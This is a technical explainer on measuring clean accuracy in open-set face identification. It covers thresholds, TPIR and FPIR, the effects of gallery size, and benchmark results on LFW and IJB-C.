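# Clean accuracy of face-recognition models in open-set identification with enrolled subjects

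## Open-set identification and the meaning of clean accuracy

Face identification means working out who a face image shows by comparing it with a stored set of labelled images. The stored set is the gallery, the people in it are the enrolled subjects, and the image being searched is the probe. Police use face identification to search photographs from crime scenes, and passport offices use it to check whether an applicant already holds a document under another name. In most such uses, nobody knows beforehand whether the person in the probe is enrolled, which makes the task open-set identification. An open-set system has to name enrolled people correctly and return no match for anyone who is not enrolled.

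Clean accuracy is how often a system gets the right answer on images that nobody has altered to mislead it. Even a blurred frame from a surveillance camera counts as clean if nobody tampered with it. Adversarial examples are images that an attacker has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. In *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition under attack, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) study changes to the pixels of a digital image as well as changes a person could wear, such as a printed eyeglass frame or a face mask with a coloured grid. The attacker may want to avoid being recognised (dodging) or to be taken for someone else (impersonation). The attack success rate is the share of attacked probes on which the attacker achieves their goal. Studies differ in which probes they count, and success on a probe that the system already got wrong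 is little evidence that the attack worked.

### How a search works

*Deep Face Recognition* (Wang and Deng, 2018), a survey of the field, divides a system into three modules. The first detects the face in the picture. The second locates landmarks on the face and uses them to move it into a standard position, which is called alignment. The third, a neural network, turns the aligned face into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that should be close to the vectors of other photos of the same person and far from everyone else's. Developers use vectors of different lengths. In the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a large test of mostly commercial algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the stored data for a face ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

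Günther, Cruz and colleagues point out in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) that the network usually learns from people other than those it will later identify. During training, it sorts photos into a fixed list of identities. The builders then remove the classification layer and keep the vector that fed into it. The operator can therefore enroll a new person without retraining the network, by running one or more photos through it and storing the result with a name.

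To search, the system compares the probe's embedding $p$ with every gallery embedding $g$. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$s(g,p)=\frac{g\cdot p}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a subject has several gallery photos, the system needs a rule for combining them; Günther and colleagues try keeping the highest of the similarities and, alternatively, averaging the gallery vectors before comparing. The system then sorts the enrolled subjects by score. The best match has rank 1.

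Without a threshold, the search always returns someone, since some gallery entry has to be the closest. A threshold removes candidates that score below it, so the candidate list can be empty. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2021), the final draft of the international standard for biometric terms, defines a candidate list as a set of zero, one or more candidates. According to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), most open-set biometric systems use a threshold this way, labelling a probe "not in gallery" when its highest score is below the threshold.

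Operators set the threshold to suit the job. In NIST's scheme, the threshold for access to a gym or a cruise ship is high, and the system returns one candidate. The threshold for a watchlist of deported people is also high, and the correct response is usually an empty list. An investigator with a crime-scene photo sets the threshold to zero, asks for a fixed number of candidates and looks through them all.

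### Verification, identification and the two meanings of "open-set"

"Face recognition" covers more than one task, so an accuracy figure can refer to different things. In verification, the system compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. Its two error rates are the false match rate (FMR), the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above the decision threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of same-person comparisons that score below it. Many papers report the true accept rate (1 − FNMR) at a given false accept rate, their term for FMR.

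Identification compares one probe with many gallery entries. In closed-set identification, every probe shows an enrolled subject, so the system can return whoever ranks first. This is rare outside the laboratory. The exceptions NIST gives are a cruise ship on which every passenger is enrolled and the matching of dental records after an air crash. In open-set identification, some searches are mated, meaning that the probe shows an enrolled subject, and others are non-mated. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) note in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that the field has no standard terminology or protocol. They call the two kinds of search "mate-present" and "mate-absent", but used "in-gallery" and "out-of-gallery" in earlier work.

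A worse confusion comes from machine learning, where "open-set" often describes the training data rather than the gallery. Tong and colleagues call a system closed-set if everyone in the test was also in the training set, and open-set if there is usually no overlap. (They even describe test identities as "enrolled in the training set".) Wang and Deng avoid the confusion by calling the training distinction "subject-dependent" and "subject-independent". *FACESEC* reports that open-set systems are more vulnerable to attack than closed-set ones. But its open-set tests are verification tests, in which the systems compared pairs of images of people who were not in the training data. The systems did not search a gallery, so the finding does not directly measure how well a system rejects people who are not enrolled.

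MegaFace, a public benchmark with up to a million distractor images, is open-set in one sense and closed-set in the other. Wang and Deng list it among the benchmarks that require training and test people to be different, so it is open-set in the training sense. NIST criticises it for running only mated searches, which makes it closed-set in the gallery sense.

The opposite case appears in the work of Günther and colleagues, who want a system that can ignore airport staff. The staff pass the camera every day but are not on the watchlist, so developers can include them in training as "known unknowns". Two of the study's three scoring methods are trained on photos of both the enrolled people and these known unknowns. One test set contains new photos of only those two groups. The two methods have therefore been trained on everyone in the set, yet many of the probes have no mate in the gallery.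 The gallery sense applies to clean accuracy with enrolled subjects, because "enrolled" means having an image in the gallery, regardless of who was in the training data.

### Outcomes and rates

Suppose the system returns at most one candidate. A probe of an enrolled subject can then end in three ways:

- the right identity comes back, at or above the threshold;
- a wrong identity comes back, at or above the threshold;
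- nothing comes back.

If a probe shows someone who is not enrolled, the correct result is an empty candidate list, and any match returned is an error.

The standard rates are counts of these outcomes. In NIST's definitions, $N$ is the number of enrolled subjects, $T$ the threshold and $R$ the number of top-ranked candidates that anyone will look at. The false negative identification rate is

$$\text{FNIR}(N,R,T)=\frac{\text{mated searches with the mate outside the top }R\text{ or scoring below }T}{\text{all mated searches}}$$

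and the true positive identification rate is its complement, $\text{TPIR}(N,R,T)=1-\text{FNIR}(N,R,T)$. The false positive identification rate uses the other set of searches:

$$\text{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{non-mated searches returning any candidate at or above }T}{\text{all non-mated searches}}$$

Rank-1 accuracy is TPIR with a one-candidate list and no threshold, $\text{TPIR}(N,1,0)$. It is the default metric in academic work. A correct match with a poor score that barely beats the runner-up adds as much to it as an unmistakable match.

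A mated search that returns the wrong person counts as a miss, just like one that returns nothing. This error does not affect FPIR, which covers only non-mated searches. A system that regularly mistook one enrolled person for another could therefore have an FPIR of zero. Measuring impersonation among enrolled people requires counting these errors separately.

Names and definitions also vary between papers. Günther and colleagues call TPIR the "detection and identification rate" and FPIR the "false alarm rate". The first name shows that a hit has to meet two conditions, one on score and one on rank. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), on recognising people from far away, builds both conditions into its training loss, which penalises failures of detection and of identification. *IDFace* (2025), on protecting stored face data, reports TPIR and FPIR for identification and the accept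 rates for verification. Wang and Deng describe FPIR as a share of comparisons, which is closer to FMR. Because every search involves $N$ comparisons, this share can be far smaller than the usual FPIR.

Clean accuracy with enrolled subjects is TPIR on clean mated probes, for a stated gallery, list length and threshold. It means little without the FPIR at the same threshold. At a threshold of zero, TPIR is at its maximum, but FPIR is 100% because every search returns candidates. A high TPIR reported alone may therefore reflect only a lax threshold. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. According to Pangelinan and colleagues, rejecting an enrolled person loses a valid lead, while accepting a stranger makes every returned candidate a false identification, which at worst is followed by a wrongful arrest.

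The gap can be large. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a later edition of the NIST report, searched good portrait photos against 12 million enrolled people. The best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in roughly 0.1% of mated searches. When the threshold let only one non-mated search in a thousand return anybody, the two best algorithms missed the right person in 3% to 5% of mated searches, mostly because low scores from old or poor photos of the right person overlap with high scores from lookalikes and twins. These figures are from 2021, but the reason for the gap is general, since a mate can rank first and still score below the threshold.

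Small differences near 100% also matter. A fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% doubles the number of enrolled people the system fails to identify. NIST prefers to publish miss rates, on the grounds that readers stop noticing changes in the high nineties.

### A worked example

In this example, the gallery contains five people: Ana, Ben, Chloe, David and Emma. Of the ten probes, six are mated (Ana appears twice) and four show strangers. The system returns at most one candidate per probe. The scores below are invented, and every score not shown is under 0.40.

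| Probe | Person shown | Rank-1 candidate | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana | 0.82 | right | right |
| 2 | Ana | Ana | 0.55 | right | nothing |
| 3 | Ben | Ben | 0.71 | right | right |
| 4 | Chloe | Chloe | 0.36 | nothing | nothing |
| 5 | David | Emma (David second, 0.47) | 0.52 | wrong identity | nothing |
| 6 | Emma | Emma | 0.66 | right | right |
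| 7 | stranger | Ben | 0.63 | false positive | false positive |
| 8 | stranger | Emma | 0.48 | false positive | nothing (correct) |
| 9 | stranger | Chloe | 0.43 | false positive | nothing (correct) |
| 10 | stranger | Ana | 0.29 | nothing (correct) | nothing (correct) |

The counts come out as follows.

| | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 accuracy | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
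| TPIR | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| FNIR | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| FPIR | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Rank-1 accuracy is the same in both columns because it ignores the threshold. It counts Chloe's probe as correct, even though a user would not see that match at either setting. Raising the threshold loses one correct identification (Ana's second photo) and removes two false positives. It also changes David's result from a wrong name to an empty list, which is arguably an improvement, but none of the four rates reflects it.

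List length also affects the results. If the system returned two candidates at the 0.40 threshold, David's own entry, ranked second with a score of 0.47, would count as a hit and TPIR would rise to 5 of 6. The definition of FPIR makes an even bigger difference. At a threshold of 0.60, one of the four non-mated searches returns a false match, so the rate per search is 25%. Those four searches involve twenty comparisons, and one crosses the threshold, so the rate per comparison is 5%.

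A threshold of 0.60 is not a good choice either. Günther and colleagues start from the false alarm rate they are willing to accept, sort the top scores of the non-mated probes from high to low, and choose the threshold from that list. Here the sorted scores are 0.63, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.29. If one false positive in four is acceptable, the threshold can sit just above 0.48, which keeps FPIR at 25% and brings TPIR back to 67%. Careful studies therefore report TPIR at a fixed FPIR instead of at a round-numbered score, since the same score means something different for every model. They also need far more than four non-mated probes, because with four, FPIR can only change in steps of 25 percentage points. NIST ran 331,254 non-mated mugshot searches to measure rates as low as one in a thousand. Its galleries were also far larger than five people, and gallery size itself affects these rates.

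### Images in which the system finds no face

All of this assumes that every probe yields an embedding. Some don't, because the detector finds no face or the software rejects the image as too poor. A study can drop such images or count them, and the choice changes its clean accuracy. NIST counts a mated probe of this kind as a miss. If FTX (failure to extract) is the share of probes that produce no embedding, and a dagger marks the rates measured only on the remaining probes, the corrected rates are

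$$\text{FNIR}=\text{FTX}+(1-\text{FTX})\,\text{FNIR}^{\dagger},\qquad \text{FPIR}=(1-\text{FTX})\,\text{FPIR}^{\dagger}.$$

If 5% of probes fail and the system misses 2% of the rest, a study that drops the failures reports a TPIR of 98%, and one that counts them reports 93.1%. Counting failures also lowers FPIR, because a search that never ran cannot return a false match, so a system that often fails to find a face will look slightly safer on that measure.

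NIST considers this treatment appropriate where people cooperate, such as at a door they want to open. It does not recommend the treatment for uses such as visa-fraud detection, where an applicant may submit a bad photo on purpose to avoid a match. In those cases, it advises that staff investigate a failed image as though the system had raised a false alarm.

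## How gallery size and threshold set the error rates

A single comparison between photos of two different people rarely produces a false match, but a search usually makes one comparison for every person in the gallery. FPIR therefore depends on gallery size as well as the model and threshold. TPIR also depends on gallery size, though less directly.

### From one comparison to N

Suppose an operator searches a stranger's photo against a gallery of $N$ people with one image each. Each comparison reaches the threshold with probability FMR and stays below it with probability $1-\text{FMR}$. The search correctly returns nobody only if all $N$ comparisons stay below. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, treats the comparisons as independent, so their probabilities multiply:

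$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N.$$

With $N=1$, the FPIR equals the FMR, so Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat verification as open-set identification with a gallery of one. When $N\times\text{FMR}$ is well below 1, the formula simplifies to $\text{FPIR}\approx N\times\text{FMR}$. This product is also the average number of false matches per non-mated search.

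An FMR of 0.001 is a realistic setting for verification. *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) notes that Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends it for several uses. The table shows what happens if an operator keeps that threshold for searches, and what FMR would be needed to hold FPIR at 0.3%.

| People enrolled | False matches per search at FMR 0.001 | FPIR at FMR 0.001 | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.3% |
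|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 12 million | 12,000 | 100% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

So a threshold set for pairwise verification cannot carry over to identification. Even with 100 people enrolled, almost one stranger in ten would get a match, and with 10,000 enrolled, practically every stranger would. Daugman concludes that a system searching $N$ people has to be roughly $N$ times better at rejecting strangers than one that verifies a single claim. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that the best threshold also varies with the conditions and the population. Each deployment therefore needs its own threshold.

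### Where independence fails

The comparisons in a search all share one probe, so they are not really independent. Some probes, perhaps because of blur or an unremarkable face, score fairly high against many people. False matches are then concentrated in a few searches, and the formula overestimates FPIR. In an extreme case, a tenth of probes might have an FMR of 0.01 while the rest never produce a false match, which gives an average FMR of 0.001. With 1,000 people enrolled, nearly every search with a high-FMR probe returns a false match and no other search does, so FPIR is 10%, while the formula gives 63%.

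Tulyakov and Govindaraju, in *Predicting Performance in Large-Scale Identification Systems by Score Resampling*, describe a similar bias in closed-set identification. Predictions that pool scores from different searches underestimate how often the system picks the right person.

The probability that at least one comparison produces a false match cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each comparison, whether or not the comparisons are independent. FPIR therefore cannot exceed $N\times\text{FMR}$, provided that the FMR is correct for the probes and gallery in question. The FMR is often incorrect for them, and FPIR is then usually higher than predicted.

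Relatives are one reason, because a test that compares random pairs of people includes hardly any twins, while a large gallery contains many. If a stranger's identical twin is in the gallery, the search will probably return the twin however many other people are enrolled. NIST found that twins often score above the threshold even when it is set so that only one in a thousand non-mated searches returns anyone. If just 0.3% of non-mated probes have an identical twin in the gallery, twins alone can bring the FPIR to 0.3%.

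Labelling errors have the same effect. When one person is in the gallery under two names, a correct match between two of their photos may be counted as false. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) show how much a few such errors can distort a strict threshold. They tested a model on a public set of celebrity photos in which some people appeared under more than one label. At an FMR of one in ten million, the model missed 72% of same-person pairs. After they merged the duplicates, it missed 3.6%, because the duplicates had pushed the threshold above the scores of most true matches.

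Demographic similarity also matters, because false matches are more common between people of the same sex, age group and origin. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the formula to handle this. If the gallery holds $n_j$ people from group $j$, and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between groups $i$ and $j$, a probe from group $i$ has

$$\text{FPIR}_i=1-\prod_j(1-\text{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j}.$$

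Drozdowski and colleagues measured the group rates for ArcFace, a widely used open-source model, at a threshold giving an overall FMR of 0.1%. The FMR was 0.414% between two women and 0.031% between a woman and a man. When a woman's photo is searched against 100 enrolled people, the formula gives an FPIR of 34% if they are all women and 3% if they are all men. Using the overall FMR instead gives 9.5% in both cases.

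### How well the formula fits

Drozdowski and colleagues then compared the group formula with actual searches, using galleries of 100 to 2,000 people from MORPH, an academic face dataset, after removing twins, duplicates and mislabelled images. In most cases the formula overestimated FPIR, by up to 24 percentage points. For searches with women's photos in a gallery of 1,000 people, half of them women, it predicted an FPIR of about 89%, but the measured rate was about 66%. With 100 people enrolled, the gap never exceeded about five points. The formula would overestimate FPIR if false matches clustered on certain probes.

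Light-skinned people were the exception, with the formula underestimating their FPIR by up to 14 points. With 1,000 people enrolled, half of them light-skinned, it predicts about 12%, but the measured rate was about 19%. Dependence cannot explain this, since 19% exceeds even the sum of the pairwise probabilities. The pairwise rates must have been too low for these searches. The study suggests that the cause may be the low starting FMR for this group or lookalikes in the dataset. The formula predicted the ratio of one group's FPIR to another's much better.

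This was one model on one dataset, at a verification threshold that made many of the FPIRs very high. It is weak evidence of how accurate the formula is at the low FPIRs that a watchlist needs.

The formula does not apply to some systems. According to NIST, most identification algorithms compare the probe with every gallery entry and sort the scores, but a significant minority do something else. Some adjust the scores so that FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. The only way to learn the error rates of such a system is to run searches.

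Theory can therefore give an estimate of FPIR from a known FMR, and an upper bound of $N\times\text{FMR}$. Phillips (1999) also proved that a system's verification curve sets a lower bound on its closed-set identification curve. But theory cannot supply the FMR itself at a strict threshold, where twins, lookalikes and labelling errors produce most of the false matches. Extrapolating from looser thresholds is possible but risky. A standard on such extrapolation, *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models*, covers FMR in verification and explicitly excludes the FPIR of one-to-many searches.

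### Why TPIR falls as the gallery grows

Enrolling more people does not change how similar two photos of the same person are. Pairwise error rates should therefore not depend on gallery size, and *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) confirms this for face data, with the same false rejection rate at a fixed false acceptance rate for 1,000 and 10,000 people. In a system that only makes $N$ pairwise comparisons, the correct person's score also stays the same as the gallery grows, but TPIR still falls for two reasons.

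One is the threshold. Holding FPIR steady while the gallery grows tenfold requires an FMR ten times lower, and so a higher threshold, which more of the true matches fail to reach. If the candidate list is long enough to include every match above the threshold, the miss rate is simply

$$\text{FNIR}\approx\text{FNMR}(T),\quad\text{where }T\text{ is chosen so that }\text{FMR}(T)\approx\frac{\text{FPIR}}{N}.$$

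This makes it possible to estimate TPIR from verification results. Dai and colleagues measured one model's FNMR on photos of about 10,000 people, after removing everyone their audit had flagged as present in the training data. The FNMR was 1.65% at an FMR of 10⁻⁴, 4.49% at 10⁻⁵ and 19.14% at 10⁻⁶. For an FPIR of 1%, these figures give the following estimates.

| People enrolled | FMR needed | Predicted TPIR |
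|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 95.5% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% |

These predictions assume independence, and nobody ran the searches to check them. But the same model with the same photos could plausibly have a clean accuracy of 98% or 81%, depending only on how many people are enrolled.

A larger gallery also makes it harder for the right person to rank first. If the system returns one candidate, that person has to outscore everyone else in the gallery. Suppose the right person's score is so high that only one stranger in a million would beat it. If strangers' scores are independent, the right person ranks first 99.9% of the time in a gallery of 1,000 but only 37% of the time in a gallery of a million, even though the pairwise similarity is the same in both.

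When the threshold is strict, competition from other enrolled subjects lowers TPIR only slightly. A lookalike can displace a mate that is above the threshold only by scoring above the threshold too, and the share of searches in which a lookalike scores that high is about equal to the FPIR. At an FPIR of 0.3%, displacement therefore lowers TPIR by at most about 0.3 percentage points. With no threshold, displacement is the only thing that lowers rank-1 accuracy as the gallery grows.

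Most published measurements of how accuracy changes with gallery size are of this kind, without a threshold. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that rank-1 accuracy falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, from 1,000 to 64,000 people. In NIST's 2019 report, the most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of mated searches with 640,000 people enrolled and 0.31% with 12 million. NIST describes the growth as a power law, $\text{FNIR}\approx aN^b$, with $b$ around 0.06 for some of the better algorithms. At that exponent, a gallery ten times larger produces about 15% more misses.

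This slow growth does not show how gallery size affects TPIR at a fixed FPIR. Under the formula, enrolling ten times as many people raises the threshold by as much as demanding an FPIR ten times lower. How much TPIR falls as a result depends on how steeply misses rise with the threshold at that point. For one of the leading algorithms in the same NIST report, searching a gallery of 12 million people, misses hardly rose until the threshold was high enough that only about one non-mated search in 400 produced a false positive, and then they rose quickly.

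### Several images of each enrolled person

Extra gallery photos of a person help because a probe may resemble one more than another. If the system keeps the highest similarity, adding a photo can raise the right person's score but never lower it. Averaging the embeddings instead evens out peculiarities of single photos, such as odd lighting or a turned head, and leaves more of what the photos have in common. NIST found that enrolling several images cut miss rates by up to half, partly because the latest photo of a person is sometimes worse than an older one.

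The benefit is smaller than it would be if the photos failed independently. If each of two photos had a 10% chance of failing to match the probe, independence would imply a 1% chance that both fail. But a badly blurred probe is likely to match neither photo.

Keeping the highest score also gives strangers more chances to match. A gallery of 1,000 people with five photos each involves 5,000 comparisons, so the cap on FPIR becomes $5{,}000\times\text{FMR}$. The true increase is less than fivefold, since a stranger who does not look like Ana in one photo will probably not look like her in the other four. Averaging avoids the extra comparisons because it stores one vector per person. In NIST's tests with several images per person, some algorithms kept FPIR steady or reduced it, while others returned more false positives. A study that changes the number of gallery photos should therefore set the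 threshold again before comparing TPIRs.

### How many probes a test needs

Every measured rate also has sampling error, which depends mainly on the number of errors in the test. For a low error rate measured from $k$ independent errors, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the measured rate. The rule of 30, which Dai and colleagues trace to work on speaker recognition, requires at least 30 errors before anyone relies on the rate. With 30 errors, the 95% margin is about ±36% of the estimate. A looser rule of ten, common in computer vision, allows a margin of ±62%.

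Observing 30 errors takes about 1,500 mated probes if a system misses 2% of enrolled people, and about 10,000 non-mated probes if its FPIR is 0.3%. These numbers assume independent searches, and ten photos each of 150 people provide less information than single photos of 1,500 people. Comparisons in pairwise tests are not fully independent either. Dai and colleagues estimate that 15.6 million different-person comparisons in IJB-C, a public benchmark, are equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones at an FMR of 10⁻⁶.

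A test with no errors at all still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent mated searches without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n=100$, the limit is 2.95%, so "100% clean accuracy" on 100 people, with one probe each, is compatible with a true TPIR of about 97%. A system with a true TPIR of 99% would get a perfect score on such a test 37% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that TPIR is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 probes without a miss.

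Even that limit of 97% applies only to the gallery size and threshold used in the test. In a gallery of 100, each mate is ranked against 99 other entries. A mate with a mediocre score, which a random stranger would exceed once in a thousand comparisons, still ranks first about 91% of the time. In a gallery of 10,000, the same score would almost never rank first.

The 100 people also provide little evidence about how often strangers would be falsely matched. They form 4,950 different pairs. Even if all the pairs were independent and none produced a false match, the FMR could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, a search of 100 people would return a false match for about 6% of strangers, and a search of 10,000 people would return one for nearly all of them.

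## Tests on public face datasets

Most published accuracy figures come from a few public photo collections, largely of politicians, athletes and entertainers. Anyone can download these collections to repeat a test. Two of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and IJB-C, have well-known open-set protocols. LFW dates from 2007 and contains 13,233 news photos of 5,749 people. IJB-C is newer and harder, and includes low-resolution photos and blurred video frames. It is part of a series funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

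### An open-set protocol for LFW

LFW started as a verification benchmark with 6,000 pairs of photos. Günther and colleagues turned it into an open-set identification test by sorting people according to how many photos the dataset has of them:

- The 602 people with more than three photos are the known people, who make up the gallery.
- The 1,070 people with two or three photos are the known unknowns. The system sees one photo of each during training but does not enroll them.
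- The 4,069 people with a single photo are the unknown unknowns, whom the system first meets as probes. (The paper also gives this number as 4,096, apparently by swapping two digits.)

The first three photos of each known person go into both the gallery and the training set. Their other photos are the mated probes. Some people have only one mated probe, while George W. Bush has 527. The non-mated probes are 1,334 further photos of the known unknowns and the single photos of the unknown unknowns.

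All the embeddings come from VGG-Face, a network released in 2015. The study compares three ways of turning them into scores. The simplest uses the unmodified cosine similarity between probe and gallery.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) learns a projection of the embeddings that brings photos of the same person together and moves photos of different people apart. It treats all the known unknowns as one extra class, for a total of 603 classes. The system then compares the projected vectors by cosine similarity.

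The extreme value machine (EVM) looks at how close other people come to each gallery photo. It measures the cosine distance from that photo to every training photo of someone else, multiplies the distances by 0.7 and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 500 smallest. A probe at distance $d$ from the gallery photo then gets the score

$$\Psi=e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

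where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. If a person has many lookalikes, $\lambda$ is small and a probe has to come closer to reach the same score. A single threshold on $\Psi$ therefore works like a separate similarity threshold for each enrolled person.

Without a threshold, the three methods did almost equally well, with rank-1 accuracy of up to 96%. When the strangers were known unknowns, LDA and the EVM clearly beat plain cosine similarity at low false alarm rates. When they were unknown unknowns, LDA lost most of its advantage at those rates, probably because it had learned to recognise a particular set of strangers. The EVM did best, but at an FPIR of 1% it identified only about 60% of the probes of enrolled people. Günther and colleagues give the example of an airport camera that films 100 travellers a minute, which would raise a false alarm every minute and miss 40% of the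 wanted people who walked past.

The protocol somewhat favours LDA because the gallery photos are also training photos. The team also tuned LDA and the EVM on the test probes, although the settings made little difference. The dataset's small size is a more lasting problem. At an FPIR of 0.1%, only about four unknown unknowns produce a false positive, so a single odd photo can move the threshold.

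Günther and colleagues concluded that thresholding raw similarity scores is a weak solution, but later results suggest that the embeddings were the larger problem. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) used the same split with newer networks in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*. With ArcFace embeddings and plain cosine similarity, TPIR was 99.5% at an FPIR of 1% and 79.2% at 0.1%. They also trained a small extra network on the gallery photos and the known unknowns, using several loss functions designed to separate strangers from enrolled people. On LFW, none of these versions beat plain cosine similarity at either FPIR. They did not test the EVM, which might still have helped.

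The extra network was more useful on UCCS, a set of surveillance photos of students on a university campus. At an FPIR of 1%, the best version raised TPIR from 70.1% to 73.3%. On UCCS, unlike LFW, the system has to find the faces itself, and anything it mistakes for a face counts as a non-mated probe.

### The two galleries of IJB-C

IJB-C contains 3,531 people, divided into two galleries with nobody in common. IJB-B, its smaller predecessor, has the same design. A one-to-many test on IJB-C runs as follows:

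1. The tester enrolls the first gallery, which has 1,772 people.
2. The system searches every probe against it. Probes of people in this gallery are mated, and probes of people in the other gallery are non-mated.
3. The tester sets the threshold for a chosen FPIR, such as 1%, and measures TPIR.
4. The tester repeats the procedure with the second gallery, which has 1,759 people, and averages the two TPIRs.

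Everyone is enrolled in one run and a stranger in the other. This is an advantage over the LFW protocol, which enrolls the people with the most photos, and so probably the most famous.

The IJB-C benchmark sorts about 127,000 photos and video frames into 19,593 probes. Most probes contain several images, which the system combines. According to Vareto and colleagues, the gallery images are mostly good still photos, while the probes are mainly low-resolution photos and blurred frames. A system therefore has to match poor images to good ones, as it would with footage from a camera.

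### Comparing losses and architectures

The most useful recent comparison is in the appendix of *IDFace*, which tested several models on the same data before encrypting their embeddings. The models differ in network, training photos and training loss (the quantity minimised during training).

ArcFace is the usual reference point. The name refers to a loss as well as to models trained with it. Training gives every person in the training set a reference direction. If $\theta_y$ is the angle between a photo's embedding and the right person's direction, and $\theta_j$ is the angle to another person's direction, the loss for that photo is

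$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $s$ is a scaling constant. The margin $m$ makes the photo count as further from its own person than it really is. To bring the loss down, the network has to pull photos of the same person closer together than it would need to just to classify them correctly. ElasticFace draws the margin at random for each photo, and AdaFace adapts it to image quality. SphereFace2 replaces the contest between all identities with a separate yes-or-no decision for each one.

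| Model | Network | Training photos | LFW verification accuracy | TPIR at FPIR 1% | TPIR at FPIR 0.1% | TPIR at FPIR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ResNet-100 | MS1MV3 | 99.83% | 95.4% | 89.0% | 64.7% |
| SphereFace2 | ResNet-100 | MS1MV3 | 99.78% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 52.0% |
| ElasticFace | ResNet-100 | MS1MV3 | 99.82% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 60.2% |
| AdaFace | ResNet-101 | WebFace12M | 99.82% | 96.4% | 85.8% | 65.6% |
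| AdaFace with KPRPE | Vision transformer | WebFace12M | 99.82% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 60.9% |

The TPIRs are for IJB-C. KPRPE is a method that tells the transformer where facial landmarks are.

On LFW verification, the best and worst models differ by only 0.05 percentage points, or three pairs out of 6,000. On IJB-C, the gap grows to 1.5 points at an FPIR of 1%, 4.7 points at 0.1% and 13.6 points at 0.01%. A score of 99.8% on LFW is therefore of very little use for predicting how many enrolled people a model will identify under a strict threshold.

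The wide gaps in the last column do not show which model is best. Roughly half of the 19,593 probes in each run are non-mated, so an FPIR of 1% corresponds to about 98 false positives, 0.1% to about ten and 0.01% to one. At 0.01%, the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring non-mated probe.

*IDFace* reports results for the two galleries separately, and they differ widely at low FPIRs. At an FPIR of 0.01%, the ResNet version of AdaFace identified 51.7% of mated probes with one gallery enrolled and 79.5% with the other. The thresholds were 0.79 and 0.63, respectively. A similarity of 0.79 is very high for two different people, so a labelling error may have raised the first threshold. At 0.1%, the results were 80.0% and 91.6%, a bigger gap than between any two models in the table. At 1%, they were 97.1% and 95.8%.

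The encryption method replaces each number in an embedding with −1, 0 or 1. This discards information, so it should not improve recognition. Yet at an FPIR of 0.01%, ArcFace's TPIR rose from 64.7% to 70.7% with one setting and fell to 52.9% with another. The study attributes such gains to chance.

The choice of loss hardly matters at an FPIR of 1%, where the comparison is most reliable. The three models trained on MS1MV3 are within 0.4 points of each other. MagFace, another loss tested on the same network and photos, may be an exception, because it reached only 85.6% at an FPIR of 0.1% and did worse than the others on IJB-C verification. The architecture matters just as little, since AdaFace gets the same result with a convolutional network and a transformer.

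The two AdaFace models miss about a quarter fewer enrolled people than the other three, but they were trained on different photos. Verification results that Dai and colleagues collected from earlier papers suggest that the training photos are the main reason. With the same ResNet-100 network and an FMR of 10⁻⁵, a model trained on WebFace42M accepted 96.2% of same-person pairs in IJB-C, compared with 94.1% for one trained on the older and smaller MS1MV2.

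Network size seems to matter more when the threshold is very strict. Dai and colleagues trained a large and a small vision transformer on the same photos and tested both on computer-generated faces of 99,999 invented people. At an FMR of 10⁻⁴, the large network missed 11.5% of same-person pairs and the small one 12.9%. At 10⁻⁸, roughly what a gallery of 10,000 people needs for an FPIR of 0.01%, the large network missed 63.3% and the small one 83.8%. The test has enough different-person pairs to measure such a low FMR. But synthetic faces were much harder than real ones for another model in the study, so the miss rates themselves may not apply to real photos.

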